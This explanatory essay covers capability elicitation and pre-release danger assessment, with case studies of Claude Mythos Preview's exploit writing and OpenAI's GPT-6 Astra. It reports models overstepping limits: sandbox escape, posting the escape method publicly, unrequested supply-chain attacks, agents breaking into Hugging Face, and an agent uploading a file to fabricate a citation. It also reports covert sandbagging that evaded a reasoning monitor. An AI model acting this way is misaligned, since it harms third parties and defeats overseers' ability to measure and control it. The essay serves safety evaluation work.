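Models pretrained with similar amounts of computation scored very differently, and the gap between a model's score just after pretraining and the attainable score depended on the task. The gap was small on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but large on maths and instruction-following. A developer who tests a model straight after pretraining will therefore get a fairly good idea of what it knows, but may badly underestimate the maths it could do after further training.

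The attainable score was stable over time on four of the six tests, where predictions from older models were within about two percentage points of the intended coverage. On maths it kept rising, so later models got better results from the same amount of pretraining computation. The later models may have had better training data, since models with equal computation can learn from different text, so the rise doesn't show that the older models had all that ability hidden.

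### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Kojima's prompt reveals an ability the model already had, since it changes no parameters and contains no maths. This is harder to claim for tools, because a model with a calculator can do sums that the model alone can't. It is hardest to claim for further training, which could teach a model almost anything given enough examples.

A before-and-after comparison can't settle the matter. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can have the same score before training and improve with it. They propose measuring how much the model had to learn on the way:

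EDL = sum over the training examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, for a loss of 1 bit per question, and both finish at 0.1 bits. If the first model drops to 0.1 after five questions, its total loss above that final level is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. If the second keeps guessing for 500 questions before it drops, its total is 450 bits. The first model could almost certainly answer the questions already and only had to learn what the test required.

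Experiments support the idea. *Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to real models, reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level, and sometimes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments that limit how many parameters training can change. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully trained one, and changing thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as 200 letters of text. That is too little to hold a maths course, but it might be enough to teach a model the expected answer format, which would account for some of the gain.

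The best way to tell whether further training reveals an ability or teaches it would be to train two models on the same text, but with everything relevant to the ability removed for one of them. Researchers would then give both models the same further training. If the model that had seen the relevant text improved after ten examples and the other needed 10,000, the further training would have mostly revealed the ability in the first and taught it to the second. If both improved at the same rate, it would have taught the ability to both. This experiment would be expensive with a large model, and the attempts to remove translations from PaLM's training text show how hard it is to remove everything relevant.

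*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation and uses existing models. Researchers train a random fraction of a model's parameters and divide the resulting score by the score from training all of them. They do the same with control models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. If they are right about the controls, a much higher ratio in the first model suggests that it already had the behaviour.

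Researchers can also hide an ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduces models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can check which methods find it without the password. In similar experiments in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), further training worked best and few-shot prompting worked fairly well. An ability that nobody hid deliberately may be easier or harder to find, so these experiments can't show how often testers miss one in an ordinary model.

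### A score as a lower bound

For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, it may not matter much whether cheap further training reveals a dangerous ability or creates it. What matters is how well the model could perform with the methods that a user can afford:

ability within budget B = the highest score from any method that costs no more than B

A test tries only some of those methods, so its result can't be higher than this maximum, apart from luck and leaked test questions. Wei and colleagues likewise say that ordinary prompts give only a lower bound on what a model can do. GPT-3's score of 15.6% on GSM8K was a correct measurement of its performance with eight examples without worked solutions, one attempt per problem and no calculator, but with other methods it could score at least three times as high.

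A low score is more informative if the testers tried hard to raise it. Failure after further training on hundreds of good examples is much stronger evidence that an ability is missing than failure with one prompt. Even then, the result covers only the methods available at the time, and Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes found hidden abilities long after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers apply protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach the level they consider dangerous.

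## Claude Mythos Preview and cyberattack ability (2026)

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, largely because it was so good at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post Anthropic published the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (working for long stretches without human help).

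If that is right, the case resembles GPT-2's ability to translate French, but much more is at stake. The claim is also harder to check because Anthropic has published far less about this model's training than OpenAI did about WebText.

### Anthropic's own tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never succeeded at writing exploits on its own. In several hundred attempts, it turned known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

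Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the model, describes the formal version of this test as 250 trials. If the 181 successes come from those trials, the success rate was 72%. But almost every successful trial used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version, and the test program lacked some of the browser's usual defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It could use four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could use one, unreliably.

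Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better when the two best flaws were left out. Anthropic guesses that it identified them as promising and spent its effort on them, but couldn't turn them into an attack. A tester who had run only the version with those flaws would have underestimated the model.

A second test covered about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash a model could cause, with level 5 meaning complete control of the program.

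| Result | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at level 3 | 1 | A handful at levels 3 and 4 |
| Level 5, complete control | 0 | 10 |

The new model was a bit more than twice as good at the bottom of the scale, while at the top the number of successes rose from zero to ten in 7,000. How sudden the improvement looks depends on where the tester sets the cutoff, as with the photographs that Schaeffer and colleagues scored. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, though an attacker may need only one success.

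Standard tests revealed much less. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran only 35 of them because of limits in its test infrastructure, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. AI World notes that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 100% when allowed 30 tries, so there was hardly any room left to improve. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. The gap may be smaller, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses an updated 74% for the older model.

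A model may also remember old vulnerabilities from its training text, so Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws that nobody had reported. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings, and cost less than $20,000 in total. The training data could not have contained the answer, so this is better evidence of real skill than any of the test scores.

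Anthropic reports thousands more serious flaws. Outsiders can't confirm most of them yet, because over 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the reports for the company and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some of the findings it withheld, so that it can later prove it had them in April.

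### The simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model independently. AISI's main result comes from a test on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack.

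AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | Not stated |

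The two columns give different impressions of the same progress. If the steps were independent, the earlier formula for long answers would apply, and a model that got each of the 32 steps right 90% of the time would complete the attack 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 96% per step, it would complete it 27% of the time. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but this shows how a modest gain in reliability can take a model from no complete attacks to several. Opus 4.6 completed no attacks, but its 16 steps were a warning that a later model might.

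Ten attempts is also a small sample. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success, the newer one would beat the older by three or more successes about one time in eight. The improvement is more believable because the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before.

In AISI's tests, the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly protected networks, and says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic's system card reports that in another external test, an early version of the model could not find any new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for running untrusted programs.

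### Ahead of the trend, but by how much?

AISI also tracks how quickly models' cyber abilities are improving. For a set of shorter tasks, it estimates how long each would take an expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over m months, a doubling time of D multiplies the length by 2^(m/D), so the estimates imply yearly growth of

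2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times, and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

Six months of growth from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would give 27 minutes on the slower trend and 39 on the faster one. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which take an expert about 8 to 12 hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI can't say exactly how far the two models exceeded the old trend, because they had reached the limit of what its tests can measure. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which understates what recent models can do. AISI was unsure in May whether the two models were the start of a faster trend or a one-off break from the old one.

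So an increase was expected, but its size was surprising. Still, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time by almost half in three months, so anyone relying on the February figure had good reason to expect that it might also be wrong.

The argument over general ability is more confusing. Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using many internal tests, and compared how fast its models had improved before and after a chosen date:

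slope ratio = points gained per year after the date ÷ points gained per year before it

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates Anthropic chose, and was based on only a handful of models. Anthropic also had few tests hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the error bars on its score are large.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, took the opposite view in May. ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) summarises his argument that the Epoch index puts Mythos Preview on trend with earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the same index but argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months.

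Marcus and Anthropic can both be partly right, since they use different collections of tests and the public index leaves out Anthropic's internal ones. But an average over many subjects is a poor way to judge a jump in one of them. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so the trend would have reached the same level around November 2026. That lead is a real surprise, but Marcus has a point against treating the model as if it came out of nowhere.

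### Why GPT-5.5 seemed just as good

Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that its release had caused no disaster. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models performed at a similar level.

Epoch AI attributes much of this disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably stronger. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the tests, so those tests couldn't have shown a large difference, but newer and harder tests did. Epoch estimates that GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This overlaps with the interval for Mythos Preview, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

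### Signs before April

Anthropic had anticipated some of this, writing in October 2025 that progress in AI cyber skills "could become quite fast". The following February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found, without specialised instructions, more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code.

A month before the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had correctly described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at writing exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and anyone extrapolating from that would have expected very little from the next model. There seems to be no published numerical forecast of Mythos Preview's exploit writing from before its training, so nobody can say how far off Anthropic's own expectations were.

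Anthropic soon noticed the ability. It first let its staff use an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, and publicly described the model's cyber skills six weeks later.

Anthropic did not expect the way early versions used those skills. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic stresses that the model never got access to its own parameters or to internal company systems. But the company also admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff, because its automated tests didn't imitate long sessions on networked computers very well. The tests had missed this tendency, which the model's greater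 ability made more dangerous.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch's review supports a large jump in exploit writing, but its evidence for a jump in finding vulnerabilities is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The increase suggests a much better model, but Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same vulnerabilities.

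There is some evidence that it would. AISLE, a security company, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw that someone else has found is presumably easier than finding it in a large program. A better test is curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was finding more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

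Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, as earlier models already were, and that its main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. If so, some of the ability the public learned about in April already existed, but few people had paid to use it on this scale.

### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic didn't claim that Mythos Preview had no security training at all, though its statement is easy to read that way. The company's earlier work also makes that reading doubtful.

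Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how the company assigned a small research team to improve Sonnet 4.5's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Anthropic said it would keep improving skills useful for defence.

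Anthropic doesn't state whether Mythos Preview received the same kind of training, but it would be odd if the company had abandoned it within months. Practice in finding flaws and testing defences teaches much of what an attacker needs. Better programming and more persistence could then be enough to turn a flaw into a working attack. In that case, Anthropic's statement would be accurate but much less remarkable than it sounds. The exploits would be unintended, like the recipe company's unit conversion, but the training would have included many closely related examples.

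A more sceptical explanation is that Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattack tasks through reinforcement learning, though this is guesswork from outside the company. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks which attempts worked, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Cyberattacks suit this method unusually well because success is much easier to check than to achieve, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic also already had cyber tests that it could have converted into training tasks. When a model improves far more in one area than in others, it is usually because its developer worked on that area.

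The strength of this argument depends on whether Mythos Preview's general ability was above the trend. If it was about where one would expect, as Marcus claims, general improvement doesn't easily explain a cyber score 7 months ahead of schedule, and special training looks more likely. If general ability jumped as well, as Anthropic claims, general improvement could explain more of the cyber score.

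But a spike in one area doesn't prove special training. Exploits need a long series of correct steps, so a general gain in reliability would produce the largest improvement there. The sceptical explanation also requires Anthropic's statement to be false, or at least to depend very heavily on the word "explicitly". I don't think the public evidence justifies that conclusion.

According to ClawdBytes' summary, Marcus thinks much of the gain came from symbolic tools and not from scale alone. Tools do help, since Mythos Preview could run the programs it was attacking and use a debugger. But they can't explain most of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.6 also had debuggers and other analysis tools, and Carlini and colleagues used the same simple setup as in their earlier searches for vulnerabilities.

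GPT-5.5 provides some support for Anthropic's explanation. Two companies reached similar levels within weeks of each other, which is easier to explain if the skill comes with general progress. According to The Decoder, AISI sees cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of such progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports only that further increases could follow quickly if the skill is emerging as a by-product. The caution is sensible, because AISI's tests can't show how a model learned the skill, and both companies could have added similar training.

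### What outsiders would need to see

Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" without listing the tasks. It attributes the jump in general ability to specific advances by its human researchers, which it keeps secret, although it gave external reviewers more detail. Anthropic's account therefore suggests that size alone did not cause the jump.

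A list of the reinforcement learning tasks would show whether Anthropic had rewarded the model for successful attacks, but not how much related training material contributed to its ability to carry them out. Measuring that would require repeating the removal experiments that Briakou and colleagues ran for translation, this time leaving out the security tasks, or the many articles about software flaws that any large collection of web text contains. Only a few companies could afford to do this at the scale of Mythos Preview, and small models might not write any exploits even with that material included.

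The case of PaLM shows why the check is useful. Google's chief executive had said that the model's training text lacked Bengali translations, but it turned out to contain them. Even when a developer is sincere about what a model wasn't trained on, the reliability of the statement depends on how well the developer searched the data.

### The restricted release and the later models

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Participants may use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require the restriction. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for it. They were most worried that the model could turn a flaw into a complete attack chain.

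Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, because companies can use them to find and fix bugs before releasing software. They worry about the period before that, when attackers could use such models on unpatched software. Anthropic limited access to the model to give defenders a head start. It monitors its partners' use but doesn't block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

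OpenAI used similar reasoning when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, but it was guessing about harms that mostly did not appear, whereas Anthropic had working exploits. Anthropic's lead was still short. By May, GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on many tests.

Anthropic released two successors in June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It applies safety results for Mythos 5 "by extension" to Fable 5, so they appear to be versions of one underlying model. The company had said in April that, for models on general release, it planned to block clearly harmful cyber requests and, in many or most cases, requests with both good and bad uses, such as exploit writing.

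Later models did not repeat Mythos Preview's jump in cyberattack ability. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview. On the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released, matching or exceeding Mythos 5 across its internal tests. It also reported greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in which models had behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity evaluations.

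## GPT-6 Astra and assessment before release (2026)

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its safety policy didn't require it to. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under a policy that required extra safeguards. OpenAI had defined a critical level of cyberattack ability in advance, and it decided that Astra had reached it. The case shows how a developer judges an ability before release and how much of that judgement is guesswork.

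### From a feared harm to a threshold

An assessment of this kind starts with a possible harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists cyber harms that include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI also assesses whether its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could speed up AI research.

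The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that would make the harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

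For cyberattacks, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

A hardened system has extra defences that make flaws difficult to exploit. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or how often the model has to succeed.

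Researchers therefore use tests as proxies for the threshold and try to get the model's best performance on them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. The process took about four weeks for Astra.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | States that it can't rule out the Critical level |
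| 18 August | Describes stronger safeguards for every stage of training |
| 28 August | Restarts a large reinforcement learning run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Declares that Astra has reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Begins the release with a limited set of organisations |

In its August statement, OpenAI based its caution on preliminary tests and said that it was still measuring the model. It was sensible to be cautious before the question was resolved, because if OpenAI had waited for firm evidence, it would have spent another three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

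### The evidence on Astra

One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the code and the later fix and must build an attack. It earns partial credit for up to 16 intermediate achievements, so the test can show progress before a model completes any attack.

Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects it had an unfair advantage. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

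OpenAI's security experts then had Astra try to attack a browser and an operating system. They gave it the source code, standard tools and up to 64 subagents, which are additional instances of a model working on parts of the task. The experts could stop the model for safety reasons but couldn't give it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

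The security company Irregular also tested Astra, on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks worked on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results don't quite match the definition. OpenAI describes successful attacks by its own testers on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and two systems may not count as "many". Irregular's result also suggests that Astra still couldn't breach the best-protected targets, at least with the time and tools Irregular allowed. OpenAI could reasonably have called Astra a borderline case. Choosing the higher level was cautious because it risked unnecessary safeguards rather than inadequate ones.

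The biology tests show how much a judgement can depend on elicitation. One has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's threshold is 80%, the experts' score. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%, well above the threshold. OpenAI used the higher score, though Astra's real ability probably lies between the two.

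### Safeguards and a conflicting result from AISI

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of prompts written to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and added a system that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions.

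OpenAI then tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. In one test, models faced very difficult hacking tasks and could try to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its most aligned model so far, meaning the one most likely to do what its developers and users intend.

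The UK's AISI reported on 28 September that in 29.2% of test runs, a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The runs took place in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, switched off, so 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often Astra would do this in normal use.

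Both results can be right. OpenAI based its test on an incident in July, when its agents (models that use tools and take many steps on their own) broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, so the test is good at detecting a repeat of that incident but may miss other kinds of misbehaviour. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, and a more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it attempts. Astra's higher figure could therefore partly reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to exceed its instructions.

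OpenAI had already softened its claims by then. On 9 September it added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Harms that nobody listed

OpenAI's published tests of GPT-3 left out programming, and its current list of severe risks could have similar gaps.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next few models to gain further "transformative capabilities". In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, he writes that he doesn't know what these will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

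His example from mathematics shows the value of having a test ready. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a stronger model, groundbreaking results began to appear one after another. The company hadn't foreseen when this would happen, but it noticed quickly because it was already testing its models on these problems.

Some unexpected behaviour is too odd for anyone to have listed in advance. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes an agent that had worked out an answer with computer code but needed an online source to cite. It created one by uploading a file to the public internet without asking the user. OpenAI disclosed this along with five other reports from training and evaluation. Reading records of what models did can reveal problems nobody predicted, but someone has to recognise them as problems.

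### How much a failed attack can rule out

Suppose that a model has a probability p of succeeding at an attack, and that testers run n independent attempts. The probability that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
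|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence of safety, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten in about one test out of 18. A hundred failures are much stronger evidence, but an attacker can also try a hundred times. If the true success rate is 3%, a hundred attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

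Rare successes matter in practice. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview took complete control of a program from 10 of about 7,000 starting points. If the testers had tried only 100 of those points, chosen at random, they would have had an 87% chance of seeing no complete success.

The calculation also assumes that testers and attackers use the model equally well. OpenAI acknowledges that its scores for Astra are lower bounds, and even a thousand failed attempts with a poor method could mislead testers about what the model can do.

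A model might also underperform because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

OpenAI investigated the related problem of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide this, a monitoring program that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors. The same program caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

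That is a worrying result about what Astra can do. It isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged in the safety tests, because the researchers had instructed it to underperform and hide that it was doing so. They saw no such concealment when they told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning but didn't ask it to evade the monitor.

### Tests that strong models outgrow

A model that gets every question right could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests because they had become too easy for models. Even on a new test, which asks models to work out how programs function without seeing their source code, Astra had little room for improvement, solving 99.2% of the problems when allowed four attempts at each.

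METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to check the higher figures. A regulator restricting models with a horizon above 40 hours could not have told from these results whether the rule covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

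Harder tests bring a different problem, because nobody has much experience judging which scores indicate danger. OpenAI tested Astra for Critical ability in biology by asking it to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose the threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes the choice as difficult. The score shows that Astra was far from perfect at this task, but it is weaker evidence of how close the model was to being dangerous.

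Even a well-made test can contain clues to its answers. In an older biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of OpenAI's models worked out that exactly one would bind, because a label in the test software included "single_true".

### Abilities that exist before release

A model can do harm before its developer releases it, although the phrase "pre-deployment assessment" suggests otherwise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing METR's investigation.

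Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it, so the company was better protected against its customers' agents than against its own. There was also a gap in OpenAI's policy, which required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, where the company had not yet placed any model.

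OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the incident and the early evidence on Astra led the company to strengthen its controls throughout training. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept larger runs on hold for longer while it improved the isolation of its training systems.

Unreleased models can also be well ahead of public ones. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three internal models from August, September and November. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored considerably higher than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on Anthropic's index of general ability. An assessment system that begins with an application to release a model would not cover any of the three.

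### Testing during training

Developers can respond to this by testing versions of a model during training. OpenAI now requires new Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them, and then restricts their use for an initial period. Early testing also gives a company time to build safeguards before it needs them.

The main objection is that an unfinished model may look safer than the finished one will be, especially before post-training. Researchers could give each version some further training before testing it, but doing this every time would take time and computation.

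Testing can itself be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. To find out whether a model can carry out serious attacks, researchers have to encourage it to try, often without the usual safeguards. More frequent tests make sense only if the test environment is secure enough to contain the model.

### Acting before a model reaches the threshold

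To choose the size of a safety margin, such as the buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest, a developer needs some idea of how fast the ability will grow. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a margin of six months would require action when a model could handle tasks

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 times

shorter than the dangerous length. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend by Epoch AI's estimate, so a six-month margin would probably have been too small. A margin of 13 months, the top of Epoch's range, would require a factor of about 6.8, which would catch many more models that turn out to be harmless.

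The strongest case against wide margins is the cost of restricting a model because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 over harms that mostly failed to appear. A simple rule is to restrict a model if

chance of the harm × size of the harm > cost of the restriction

Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage and the restriction would cost users $100 million in lost benefits. The restriction is worthwhile if it prevents a 2% chance of the attack, because the expected damage is $200 million. At a 0.5% chance, the expected damage is only $50 million, so the restriction isn't worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but the right decision can depend on small differences in probability, and a hundred failed attempts can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds 2% of the time.

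Astra's standard safeguards also hinder legitimate security work. Security researchers often write a harmless demonstration attack to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's special access for approved defenders. A defender without that access therefore loses almost all of Astra's help with this work, while an attacker might be able to use another company's model.

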